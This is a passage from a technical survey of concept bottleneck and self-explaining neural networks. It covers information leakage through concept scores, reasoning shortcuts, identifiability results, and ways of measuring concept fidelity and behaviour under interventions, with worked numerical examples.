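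*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) adds that learned concepts can be matched to names after training only if the network has found the true concepts up to their order and a reversible rescaling of each one. For example, a network might learn to read digits from only the sums of pairs of digits. If it consistently gives each digit a different label, even a wrong one such as "8" for a 4, a table of corrections can repair its outputs. But no table can separate two digits that get the same label.

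### Supervising the concepts but not the answer's path

A direct way to name the concepts is to train h with a concept loss, which penalizes a unit labeled "bone spur" if it computes s + n. But θ still takes the whole image as input, so the image can affect the answer without going through the concepts, even when their values are correct.

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, removed the relevance network altogether. In their design an ordinary image network extracts features and predicts the class from them. A single extra layer turns the same features into concept scores, a second classifier predicts the class from those scores, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The training loss, in words, is

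task loss + α · reconstruction loss + β · fidelity loss + μ · concept loss + γ · rotation loss.

The fidelity loss grows when the concept-only classifier's predictions differ from the main classifier's. The concept loss compares the concept scores with annotations, and μ is zero where there are no annotations. The rotation loss is self-supervised, meaning its training labels come from the data itself. The program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and an extra output is trained to identify the angle from the concept scores.

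The main classifier gives the final answer without using the concepts, so correcting a concept does not change that answer, as in a multitask network. The correction changes only the prediction of the concept classifier, which has learned to imitate the main one. With concept labels, the two classifiers agreed on 95.87% of bird images. On the other 4%, the explanation supports a different species from the one the main classifier predicts.

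What Sarkar and colleagues call "faithfulness" is also not what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola meant by it. It is the accuracy of the class prediction made from the concepts alone. They compared it with task accuracy and with "explanation error", the distance between the learned concepts and the annotations. For birds the results were:

| Model | Task accuracy | "Faithfulness" | Explanation error |
|---|---|---|---|
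| Self-explaining network | 58.81% | 58.81% | 1.34 |
| Concept bottleneck | 64.17% | 64.17% | 1.17 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, no concept labels | 63.05% | 61.49% | 1.29 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, with concept labels | 65.28% | 62.59% | 1.14 |

(The accuracies are far below those that Koh and colleagues reported for birds, but the set-up was different: a smaller image network, all 312 attributes, and a listed total of 6,033 photographs.)

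The bottleneck has a higher "faithfulness" score than the supervised version of the new model, even though the supervised version's concepts are closer to the annotations. This can happen because the score measures how much the concept layer reveals about the class, and leakage raises it. For example, "faithfulness" was 90.86% on CIFAR-10, where no concept labels were used and each of the ten concepts simply corresponded to one of the ten classes, such as cat or frog. A concept like that does little to explain why the network chose the class.

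Explanation error comes closer to measuring concept fidelity, and labels reduced it from 1.29 to 1.14. For models trained without labels, though, the error depends on which unit is compared with which annotation, and training does not fix the order of the units. Learning to predict rotation had little effect, raising "faithfulness" for birds from 61.49% to 61.81% and lowering task accuracy from 63.05% to 61.93%. It may improve the features, but it can't provide the names of concepts such as wing colours.

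### Combining labelled and unlabelled concepts

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, kept the relevances and used supervised and unsupervised concepts together. They first had to make the self-explaining network small enough for large photographs. They replaced the decoder with a discriminator, a small network that receives concept scores and image features and learns to tell whether both come from the same image. The concepts therefore have to identify their image, but the network doesn't have to reconstruct it. They also computed the concepts and relevances from one shared set of features and measured stability with respect to those features rather than the pixels. For birds, this reduced the Jacobian to 1.4% of its previous size.

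Their combined model has 112 supervised bird concepts and 144 unsupervised ones, of which half are set to zero for any given image. Its loss adds the joint bottleneck's concept loss to the task, discriminator and stability terms. The relevances weight all 256 concepts. The errors on CUB were:

| Model | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Modified self-explaining network | 0.191 | 0.053 |
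| Combined model | 0.177 | 0.028 |

The self-explaining network had no concept labels during training, so its concept error comes from a linear probe on 256 units. This provides the comparison on birds that Koh and colleagues could not run, and the result is in the same direction as on the X-rays.

It is less certain that the combined model has a slightly lower concept error than the bottleneck (0.028 against 0.031). Sawada and Nakamura describe the column as root mean squared error, but the bottleneck's entries match the figures of Koh and colleagues to three decimal places, and those figures are the share of values that were wrong. If the rows use different measures, the two errors can't be compared.

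Sawada and Nakamura credit the gain in task accuracy to the unsupervised concepts, but it could also come from how the concepts are weighted. The bird bottleneck of Koh and colleagues applies fixed weights to its concepts, while the combined model computes new weights from each image. With only 16 unsupervised concepts instead of 144, the task error was already down to 0.183, so either the first few unsupervised concepts reduced the error far more than the rest, or much of the gain came from the flexible weights.

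In a further test of what the unsupervised units do, Sawada and Nakamura replaced randomly chosen supervised concepts with unsupervised ones, keeping the total at 112. For comparison, they trained bottlenecks with the same concepts removed but not replaced. To see whether the networks still learned the removed concepts without supervision, they found the unit that correlated best with each annotated concept and averaged the squared correlations.

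As supervision shrank, the bottleneck's task performance fell considerably, while the combined model's changed only slightly. Correlation with the annotated concepts fell about equally in both. The combined model's new units made up for the lost accuracy without relearning the concepts that the labels had defined, so its task accuracy did not reflect the drop in correlation.

Sawada and Nakamura found something similar in driving scenes, where the task is to choose among actions such as "stop" and the annotations cover 21 concepts. Saliency maps for one unsupervised concept highlighted traffic signs, signals and the cars in front all at once. The maps for supervised concepts looked sensible, and Sawada and Nakamura offer them as a counterexample to the badly placed maps of Margeloiu and colleagues. But concept labels alone were not enough to ground the concepts. When they replaced their image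 network, an object detector, with a general image classifier, the maps no longer matched the concepts, and the average F1 score for concepts (1 is perfect) fell from 0.342 to 0.16.

### What has followed

The original self-explaining network is still used without concept annotations. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), for instance, uses it to decide how to allocate mobile network capacity. The model in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also learns its concepts without annotations, and computes the weight of each concept score from a vector that represents the concept in that input.

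Later work with supervised concepts has mostly used the name "bottleneck models". *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) places the 2018 network in a family of "mixtures of linear models", with successors from 2023, 2024 and 2026. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) describes a related design for text. One version has a loss that combines concept labels and task labels, and in others a language model supplies the concept values.

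*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) generalises the linear sum. The input selects a formula, which need not be a weighted sum, and the formula uses only the predicted concepts. As with θ(x), the input can influence the answer through this choice as well as through the concepts. Having a limited set of formulas bounds that influence, because choosing one of four can convey at most two bits about the image. Freely chosen relevances have no such limit.

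## What the mathematics says about the training objective

The joint loss has no term that penalizes extra information in a concept score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a unit can predict a concept well and still contain other information. A small shift in the score away from its annotation raises the concept loss only slightly, and the label predictor can use that shift as information about the label.

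### Where the two losses balance

Suppose the encoder is flexible enough to set the concept scores of every input separately. At a minimum of the joint loss, no small change in a score lowers the total, so the two gradients cancel at the bottleneck:

∂L_Y/∂ĉⱼ + λ ∂Lⱼ/∂ĉⱼ = 0.

With squared error, as in the knee models, Lⱼ = (ĉⱼ − cⱼ)² and the balance becomes

ĉⱼ = cⱼ − (1/2λ) ∂L_Y/∂ĉⱼ.

The concept score shifts away from its annotation by an amount that grows with the task gradient and shrinks with λ. If the label predictor f already predicts the correct label with near certainty from the true concepts, the task gradient and the shift are both close to zero. Otherwise, some shift remains at any finite λ. Doubling λ halves the shift only if the task gradient stays the same, which it may not, because training also changes f. A steeper f can produce the same change in its output from a smaller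 shift.

In a real network all inputs share the same weights, so the gradients cancel only when summed over the training set, and the score for a single image need not satisfy the formula.

### A worked example with two bits

In an invented example, the input contains two independent fair bits, c₁ and c₂. The answer y is 1 only if both bits are 1, and only c₁ has annotations. The bottleneck is a single probability p for c₁.

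| c₁ | c₂ | y | Clean score | Leaky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

With the clean score, the label is certain when c₁ = 0, and both labels are equally likely when c₁ = 1. The best label predictor is right 75% of the time, and its average cross-entropy is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

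The leaky scores still count as "yes" for c₁ whenever c₁ = 1, so concept accuracy stays at 100%. But a label predictor with its threshold at 0.945 can now answer every case correctly. The added concept loss is

¼(−ln 0.9) + ¼(−ln 0.99) ≈ ¼(0.105 + 0.010) ≈ 0.029 nats,

and the task loss falls by up to 0.347 nats. Leaking therefore lowers the joint loss as long as λ is below 0.347/0.029, or about 12. With scores of 0.6 and 0.9 the added concept loss is 0.154 nats and the limit is about 2.25.

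The full saving requires a steep label predictor. If f(p) = σ(w(p − 0.945)), then w has to be about 102 to give each correct answer a probability of at least 99%. With w = 10, task accuracy is still 100%, but the saving is only 0.10 nats and the limit on λ drops to about 3.5. In a logit bottleneck, the same two scores, 0.9 and 0.99, become 2.2 and 4.6, so a slope of about 4 is enough to reach 99%. If nothing limits the slope, no λ is large enough to prevent the leak, because the scores can move closer to 1. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 lower the total loss until λ reaches about 125.

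The balance from before shows up here too. Hold f fixed at w = 102. For the input (1, 0), the score that minimises the joint loss is 0.9 when λ is about 0.92. Raising λ to 5 moves it only to 0.917. (For (1, 1) both losses favour a higher score, so training would push it towards 1 rather than leave it at 0.99.)

Suppose a person correctly confirms that c₁ = 1 for the input (1, 0). The intervention sets p to 1, which is above the threshold, so the answer changes from a correct 0 to an incorrect 1. If the person gives the correct value of c₁ for every input, task accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

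A hard bottleneck would remove this leak by rounding 0.9 and 0.99 to the same value. It could still pass on information about c₂ by outputting c₁ = 0 for the input (1, 0), but that would lower concept accuracy to 75%, which anyone measuring it would notice. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that hard bottlenecks leak, though less than soft ones.

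Trained networks show the same pattern. Parisini and colleagues trained soft bottlenecks on a toy problem with two annotated binary concepts. At λ = 1, the scores for one concept already varied with the other concept and with the answer, even though concept accuracy was about the same as a hard model's. At λ = 0.01, the score distribution looked more like the answer than the concept.

As one remedy, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes adding the missing term to the loss, a penalty on any information in a unit that is not relevant to its concept. In the two-bit example, this term would directly penalize the difference between 0.9 and 0.99.

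### Complete and incomplete concept sets

The two-bit example leaks because c₁ alone doesn't settle the answer. Information theory gives the size of the gap. The conditional entropy H(Y | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor of Y can reach from Z. A bottleneck that carries only the true concepts can at best reach H(Y | C), while an unrestricted network can reach H(Y | X). If the input determines the concepts, the difference is

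H(Y | C) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | C).

A concept set is complete when this quantity is zero. In the two-bit example it is 0.347 nats, exactly the amount by which leaking can reduce the task loss.

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the predicted concepts Ĉ carry about the answer Y beyond what the true concepts C carry. If a bottleneck matches the unrestricted network's loss, its leakage must be at least I(Y; X | C), the information that the input X carries about Y beyond what C carries. Leakage can't exceed this amount, because the network computes Ĉ from X. So a bottleneck with an incomplete concept set that matches the unrestricted loss leaks exactly the information about Y that the true concepts lack.

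This holds for the loss, but only usually for accuracy. Adding a missing concept might only raise the probability of a severe grade from 70% to 90%. The best guess would be "severe" either way, so a bottleneck without leakage would make less confident predictions but be just as accurate.

A complete set of concepts does not prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues list a label predictor of the wrong form among its causes, and an example with two bits again shows why. Suppose both bits are annotated and y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The concepts determine y, but a linear f can't compute it from their true values, and its loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A linear f can separate the cases if the encoder outputs 0.499 for both concepts when both are absent, and 0.99 for the present concept when only one is present. Concept accuracy is still 100%. The concept loss rises by 0.35 nats, so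 this leak lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 2.

When the set is incomplete, the question for Espinosa Zarlenga is where the extra information should go. He calls leakage benign under two conditions. The bottleneck must contain a residual part R that supplies what the concepts lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). And the information about each concept must sit in the part that an intervention overwrites. The score of 0.9 or 0.99 violates the second condition, because setting it to 1 erases c₂. A separate unit for c₂ would survive the correction, and the model would then answer correctly. (His formal version of the condition is stricter than this. It asks that c₁ add about as much information given the rest of the bottleneck as it does given the other annotated concepts. With c₂ in its own unit, those amounts are 0.347 and 0.216 nats, so even this clean separation does not strictly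 qualify.)

He also proves that one can train for the first condition. Take the task loss with every concept set to its true value. Its lowest possible value is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C),

and H(Y | C) does not depend on the network, so minimising this loss maximises the useful information in R. The proof assumes that interventions leave R untouched and that f can represent the right probabilities. It does not cover the second condition.

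### When a bottleneck needs less data

So far the bottleneck has only been a restriction. On the knee X-rays, though, the sequential and joint bottlenecks had slightly lower errors than the standard network, and Koh and colleagues analysed a linear model to see when that can happen. The input x has d normally distributed features, the k concepts are linear functions of x plus noise of variance σ_C², and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². They compared independent training, using least squares for both steps, to a direct regression of y on x. "Excess error" is the mean squared error above that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training points n grows,

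excess error of the bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ (k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The direct regression estimates d coefficients in the presence of both kinds of noise. The bottleneck is affected by target noise only in its second step, when it estimates k coefficients.

With ten concepts and 1,000 input features, if σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the variances are swapped, the bound rises to (0.001 + 1)/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and the concepts hardly help.

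Even when the bottleneck has a tenth of the standard model's excess error, its total error may be only modestly lower. In the favourable case with n = 10,000 and input features of variance 1, the formulas behind the bound give total errors of about 1.11 for the bottleneck and 1.22 for the standard model. Noise that neither model can predict accounts for 1.1 of each total.

The assumptions are strong. Both steps are exactly linear, the concepts depend on orthogonal directions in the input, and the two regressions use separate datasets of n points each. The target depends on the input only through the annotated concepts, so the concept set is complete by construction. The bound never exceeds 1, so it can't describe a case like the bird data, where the bottlenecks lost accuracy. It also doesn't cover leakage, because independent training doesn't use the target to fit the encoder.

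The knee results partly fit the bound. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. But the bound implies a large gain only when the concepts are less noisy than the target, and it is not clear that they are in the knee data. Two radiologists assigned each grade, with a third consulted on some disagreements, while a single reader judged most of the concepts.

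### When the answers determine the concepts

Without concept labels, only the task can determine what the concepts mean. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out when it does so for models whose label predictor is a fixed logical rule. In one of their examples, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still gives the right answer each time. But if an ambulance reuses these concepts with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road. A reasoning shortcut is a set of concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

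To count the shortcuts, let α be a function that maps the true concept values g to learned ones, and let β be the rule that maps concepts to the answer. Then α fits the data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in training. The identity function, which leaves the true concepts unchanged, is one such α, and every other one is a shortcut. The count assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer, which again requires a complete concept set.

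In another of their examples, the answer is the parity of three bits: 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Even if the training data contain all eight combinations, each can map to any of the four combinations with the same parity. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 functions, of which one is right. The same reasoning shows what labels would do here:

- Labels for one of the bits leave two options per combination, or 2⁸ = 256 functions.
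- Labels for two bits leave only the correct function, because the parity then fixes the remaining bit.
- Labels for all three bits, but on only seven of the eight combinations, leave four functions, since nothing in the count stops the encoder from treating the eighth combination differently.

The amount of supervision needed depends on what the task already determines, which concepts and combinations of concepts the labels cover, and the network's architecture. For example, if the same function has to read each bit separately, only the correct function preserves parity. Marconato and colleagues trained networks until they had 30 near-optimal ones for each of three methods. They found that all of these networks learned a shortcut on the parity task, but none did when forced to keep the concepts separate.

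Bottleneck models usually learn the label predictor too, which makes more shortcuts possible. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. For a small version of a task about the parity of a sum of two digits, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. They treat concepts as correct even if they are reordered or renamed, provided the label predictor undoes the change. Their main theorem is that if this count is zero for a task, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. Besides the earlier assumptions, the theorem requires a label predictor that can't gain by spreading probability over several concept values.

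Some tasks meet this condition without any concept labels. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits with the same encoder and must output their sum. If it used one code for both 3 and 5, it would output the same answer for 3 + 1 and 5 + 1, so every digit needs its own code. If the network only has to classify the sum as odd or even, it can use one code for all even digits and another for all odd digits. In the experiments, a bottleneck without concept labels had a concept F1 score of 0.99 on the sum task, after matching its codes to digits as well as possible, and 0.09 on the parity task. Its F1 scores for the answers were 0.98 on the sum task and 0.90 on the parity task.

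Full concept labels determine the encoder but not necessarily the label predictor. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on the parity task without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. A model can fit the training pairs by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives −1 on the new pairs. The F1 score for the answers was 0.01 without extra supervision and 0.40 with concept labels. Training the label predictor on true concept values, as independent training does, left the score at 0.01 when the encoder had no labels. Combining both kinds of supervision raised it to 0.97.

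Concept labels can also reduce accuracy when the data are less clean. Marconato and colleagues used a fixed rule and the same driving scenes as Sawada and Nakamura, and found that labels raised the concept F1 score from 39.4 to 60.5 (out of 100) but lowered the score for the chosen actions from 71.4 to 68.2. The concepts for left turns stayed merged even with labels because many of the annotations were wrong.

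### From the optimum to a trained network

These results all describe the minimum of a loss, which training may not reach. In the two-bit example, suppose training starts from the clean score, with f(p) = σ(w(p − 1)). Slightly lowering the score for (1, 0) then reduces the joint loss only if w is greater than 2λ. Training increases w, because a steeper f is more certain when c₁ = 0, but under plain gradient descent w grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At λ = 1, w passes the threshold of 2 almost at once. At λ = 12, it would have to pass 24, which would take many billions of steps, and a penalty on large weights could stop it earlier. A leak that would lower the loss may therefore never appear. However, real training starts from random weights, where the scores for (1, 0) and (1, 1) already differ a little, and f may start using that difference before training reaches the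 clean solution.

The information-theoretic quantities refer to the whole population of inputs, but a network is trained on a finite sample. Each photograph usually occurs only once in the training set, so a large network can memorise its answer, including any part that is pure chance. Joint training can then lower the loss by encoding memorised answers in the concept scores, which does not help on new images. The theory does not determine how much of the leakage in a given network comes from memorisation.

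The number of shortcuts also doesn't give the probability of learning one, which depends on which solutions training prefers. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and researchers draw opposite conclusions from this "simplicity bias". Bortolotti and colleagues use it to explain why their networks merged distinct concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it to explain why networks trained with interventions encode each concept only in its own place, since encoding it again elsewhere would be more complicated. Neither explanation is a theorem, but both could be right, because Espinosa Zarlenga's networks received the true concept values during training and most of Bortolotti and colleagues' networks did not.

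The identifiability results also assume that some model in the family under study exactly matches the process that generated the data. This assumption probably fails for networks trained on photographs or X-rays, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* lists the case where no model matches as an open problem.

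## How concept fidelity is measured

Researchers can't tell from theory how much a particular network leaks, so they measure it after training by comparing the network's concepts with the annotations. The comparison may involve single concept values, whole representations, or the label predictor f's outputs when given the true concepts.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Rare concepts inflate concept accuracy. On the bird dataset, an encoder that always outputs "no" is right about 90% of the time.

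F1 combines precision P, the share of the network's "yes" predictions that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases that the network identifies: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). An encoder that never outputs "yes" has a recall of 0 and therefore an F1 of 0. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

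None of the three metrics detects leakage. The leaky encoder in the earlier two-bit example gets a perfect result on all of them, because its score for c₁ is 0 for one value of the bit and 0.9 or 0.99 for the other, which separates the two values completely.

Concept AUC does not show how much of a model's task accuracy comes from outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models to name bird species in photographs using only 22 of the 112 concepts. One was an independently trained bottleneck, and the other had 500 unlabelled units beside the concepts. Their mean concept AUCs were similar, at 93.90% and 93.65%, but their task accuracies were 47.61% and 73.31%. The second model gets much of its accuracy from outside the 22 concepts.

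### What else a representation contains

In a concept embedding model, accuracy and AUC apply only to the probability of a concept, while f receives a whole vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore introduced a concept alignment score along with that architecture. A program sorts the vectors for one concept into clusters without looking at the labels, then checks whether the images in each cluster share the same label. For a clustering Π, the homogeneity is

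1 − H(C | Π)/H(C),

which is 1 if the cluster determines the label and 0 if it gives no information about it. The score averages this over the concepts and over different numbers of clusters.

A high alignment score means that vectors with the same label lie together, but the vectors can still encode much more than the label. If the vectors for "has white wings" form one cluster per species, each cluster is perfectly homogeneous under class-level labels. With enough clusters, vectors that encode only the species would therefore get a high score for every concept.

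The two impurity scores look for this extra content. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) proposed them in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. For the oracle impurity score, a small helper classifier tries to predict concept j from the learned representation of concept i, and its AUC becomes one entry in a k × k table A(ĉ, c). A second table, A(c, c), contains the AUCs for predicting concept j from the true value of concept i. The second table is necessary because some concepts really do occur together: a bird with a yellow crown is often mainly yellow. The score is

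(2/k) · ‖A(ĉ, c) − A(c, c)‖,

where the bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. It is 0 if each representation reveals as much about the other concepts as the true concept does. If the concepts are unrelated but every representation reveals all of them, the score approaches 1 as k grows.

The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread over several representations, none of which reveals it alone. For each concept, the evaluator sets aside the representations most strongly associated with it (its "niche") and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. The score averages the results over different cut-offs for what counts as strongly associated. If the score is high, correcting a concept may leave outdated information about it elsewhere in the bottleneck.

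Both impurity scores involve only annotated concepts. If a model's score for "bone spur" also encodes the patient's age, and nobody annotated age, neither impurity score will show it.

### Correcting concepts and watching the answer

An intervention curve plots task accuracy against the number of concepts, or groups of concepts, that someone has corrected. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, but this number is also higher for a model that was accurate before any corrections. The order of the corrections affects the curve's shape, since correcting useful concepts first raises accuracy sooner.

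Unlike the measures above, the curve tests f as well as the encoder, so a bad curve is harder to diagnose. An Alignment Forum post, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports results without the majority vote that made the bird labels uniform within each species. Replacing all the predicted concepts with the original labels then lowered accuracy even in sequential models, whose encoders are trained without the species labels. Noisy labels are a likely reason, because a crowdworker's judgement of a single photograph can be a worse guide to the species than the network's estimate. Accuracy fell much further in joint models, so the post still uses the result as a proxy for how well units match their concepts. This seems reasonable for comparing models that receive the same labels.

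Interventions can harm a model even when its concept accuracy is perfect, as they did in the two-bit example. Every probability is already on the right side of 0.5, so an intervention only moves a value such as 0.9 to 1. If the answers get worse, f was relying on the exact probabilities. Concept accuracy can't reveal this because it rounds every probability to "yes" or "no".

### Leakage scores

To measure leakage more directly, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Their concepts-task leakage score concerns surplus information about the answer, and their interconcept leakage score concerns surplus information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the two conditions as

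I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) and I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

The left side of each is how much the learned representation of concept i reveals, and the right side is how much the true concept reveals. Leakage is the difference between the two sides. As with the oracle impurity score, a real association between two concepts does not count against the model.

Makonnen and colleagues instead measure the whole bottleneck at once with I(Y; Ĉ | C), the surplus information about the answer in all the predicted concepts together. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real network, so they train two classifiers to predict y. One receives only the true concepts and the other receives the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is

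log loss from c alone − log loss from c and ĉ.

If the losses on test data are 1.20 and 0.95 nats, the estimated leakage is 0.25 nats. Overconfident classifiers would distort these losses, so the researchers first adjust each classifier's confidence on separate validation data.

### Where the measures disagree

Three invented encoders show how much these measures can differ, even when task accuracy is perfect before any corrections. The first is the leaky two-bit encoder, where y is 1 only if both bits are 1 and one score carries both bits. In the second, y is 1 if exactly one bit is 1, both bits are annotated, and the encoder distorts its scores so that a linear f can compute y. The third has the same task as the first but gives c₁ a clean score of 0 or 1 and puts c₂ in a separate, unlabelled unit. Information values are in nats, and the single-concept rows cover only the annotated units.

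| Measure | One score, two bits | Distorted scores | Separate unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Oracle impurity score | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Surplus information about the answer, per concept | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Surplus information about the other concept | – | 0.693 | – |
| I(Y; Ĉ \| C) | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Task accuracy after correcting every concept | 75% | 25% | 100% |

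The second encoder responds worst to corrections, yet I(Y; Ĉ | C) is zero. The true concepts already determine the answer, so leakage is impossible by this definition. The class-level bird labels likewise determine the species, so the true value of this measure is zero for every encoder, however distorted its scores are. The measure is informative only when the concept set is incomplete.

When each concept is compared separately, errors can hide leakage. Suppose the answer is the pair (c₁, c₂), and the score for c₁ contains c₂ and nothing about c₁. The true concept and the score each provide one bit of information about the answer, so the surplus is zero even though everything in the score is leakage. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem because it would be only 50% for c₁, so a leakage score should be reported with concept accuracy.

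Both approaches also assume the annotations are correct. If a radiologist overlooks a bone spur and the encoder detects it, the encoder's score can improve the grade prediction beyond what the recorded concepts allow. The measures count that improvement as leakage, even though the encoder correctly detected the spur.

### How researchers validated the leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues compared their two scores with how models behave under interventions. They report that the scores strongly predict this behaviour, better than earlier alternatives.

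This benchmark is itself a proxy, though, because behaviour under interventions also depends on how f handles exact concept values. A model can leak and still respond well to corrections, as the separate-unit encoder does. Even a perfect leakage measure would therefore not predict behaviour under interventions perfectly.

Makonnen and colleagues avoided this problem by building data in which they controlled the leakage. They generated inputs with 500 or 2,500 features and let the first b features set the probability of each true concept. They constructed the "predicted" concept scores directly, without training a network, from the same b features plus a contribution from the remaining ones. The answer, one of five classes, depended on the true concepts and on that contribution. Raising b leaves fewer features that can leak, so the estimate should fall.

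The estimate fell in nearly every setting. The researchers used 30 values of b, averaged five runs for each, and varied the noise, the number of concepts and the size of the dataset. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the clearest trend, while estimates from a small neural network became more volatile in noisy and complex settings. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This can happen when the classifier with more inputs overfits and does worse on test data than the one with fewer.

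These experiments support using the measure to rank models. They don't establish that an estimate of 0.25 nats is accurate, because the researchers checked the direction of the trend but didn't compare the estimates with known values. The estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. The researchers suggest that a narrower bottleneck may leave more room for leakage and make estimation harder, so comparing leakage between models with different numbers of concepts would be risky.

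Much of this evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the value of each concept and can generate as many examples as they like, neither of which is true of photographs. Mutual information also becomes harder to estimate as representations get larger, because the examples cover less of the space of possible values. The estimates are therefore least dependable for the vectors in concept embedding models, which are among the architectures that people most want to test for leakage.

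### Measuring grounding

None of the scores so far reveals which part of the image the encoder used to predict a concept.

Evaluators can test grounding with saliency maps on datasets that record where each body part is. They find the peak of the map for "curved beak" and check whether it falls on or near the beak. The score is the share of images in which it does. This requires trusting the saliency method, and it checks only the peak, while the rest of the map may cover the whole bird.

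Another way to measure fidelity is to hide part of the image and see whether the concept score changes. Hiding the beak should lower the score for "curved beak", and hiding the feet should not affect it. If the score doesn't fall when the beak is hidden, the network has other evidence for the concept. If it changes when the feet are hidden, the network is using evidence from the wrong place. The test changes the input directly, so it needs no saliency map. But a grey patch over the beak also makes the photograph unlike anything in the training set, and the score may change for that reason alone. Hiding patches of the same size elsewhere gives a baseline.

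### What a good intervention curve shows

Espinosa Zarlenga describes intervenability as "an operational test of whether the model correctly uses concepts". Changing the concepts does not affect the model's answer if they are only side outputs, as in a multitask network, so a model whose answer changes as an expert would expect is evidently using them. Parisini and colleagues, however, hold that good performance under interventions does not rule out leakage.

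Concept embedding models are the main test case. On the bird task with 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that these models responded to corrections about as well as independently trained bottlenecks, which leak very little, or better. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Parisini and colleagues found that the models have interconcept leakage as well as the concepts-task leakage that they allow by design. Both findings can be true because leaked information in these models can remain after a correction and still help with the task.

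The two sides largely agree that leaky models can have good curves. Espinosa Zarlenga uses a curve as evidence of leakage. After several corrections, his model with 500 extra units was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected, which probably required extra information. He disputes that this makes the model less interpretable. He argues that critics rarely define interpretability in a way that evidence could contradict, and that a leak-free model with an incomplete concept set can't fully explain the right answer either.

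He also checked whether the leaky model uses the concepts in the same way as the independent bottleneck, by comparing the five largest weights for each species in their linear label predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a version of the leaky model without training on corrected concepts shared only 2.01 with the independent one. This is good evidence that training on corrected concepts made f rely on the named concepts, but weaker evidence about what else affects its predictions. Hundreds of smaller weights can add up to a large contribution, and the leaky model's 26-point advantage in accuracy presumably comes from the units with those weights.

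Another of his experiments shows the limits of the curve more clearly. He trained an ordinary network with no concept loss and no bottleneck, but during training he overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values and penalised wrong answers. The network became intervenable, but its own values for those units had a mean concept AUC of only 80.79%, compared with about 94% for the supervised models. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that training with interventions aligns units with concepts even without a concept loss, and the figure is far above chance. But it also means that a network can make good use of the concepts a person supplies even when its own estimates of them are considerably worse than a supervised model's.

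An intervention curve is good evidence about what f does with true concept values. A radiologist who reads the predicted scores without correcting them also needs the other measures, because she depends on what the encoder put in those scores. The curve also applies only to the kind of data the evaluator used. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may severely damage intervenability when the inputs change, for example if the X-rays come from a different machine. A curve drawn from the usual test images would not show this damage.

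## Experiments that vary the weight on the concept loss

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether a model has to lose task accuracy to predict concepts accurately. They trained joint models with different values of λ, added the standard network and the sequential model as the two ends of the range, and plotted each model's task error against its concept error.

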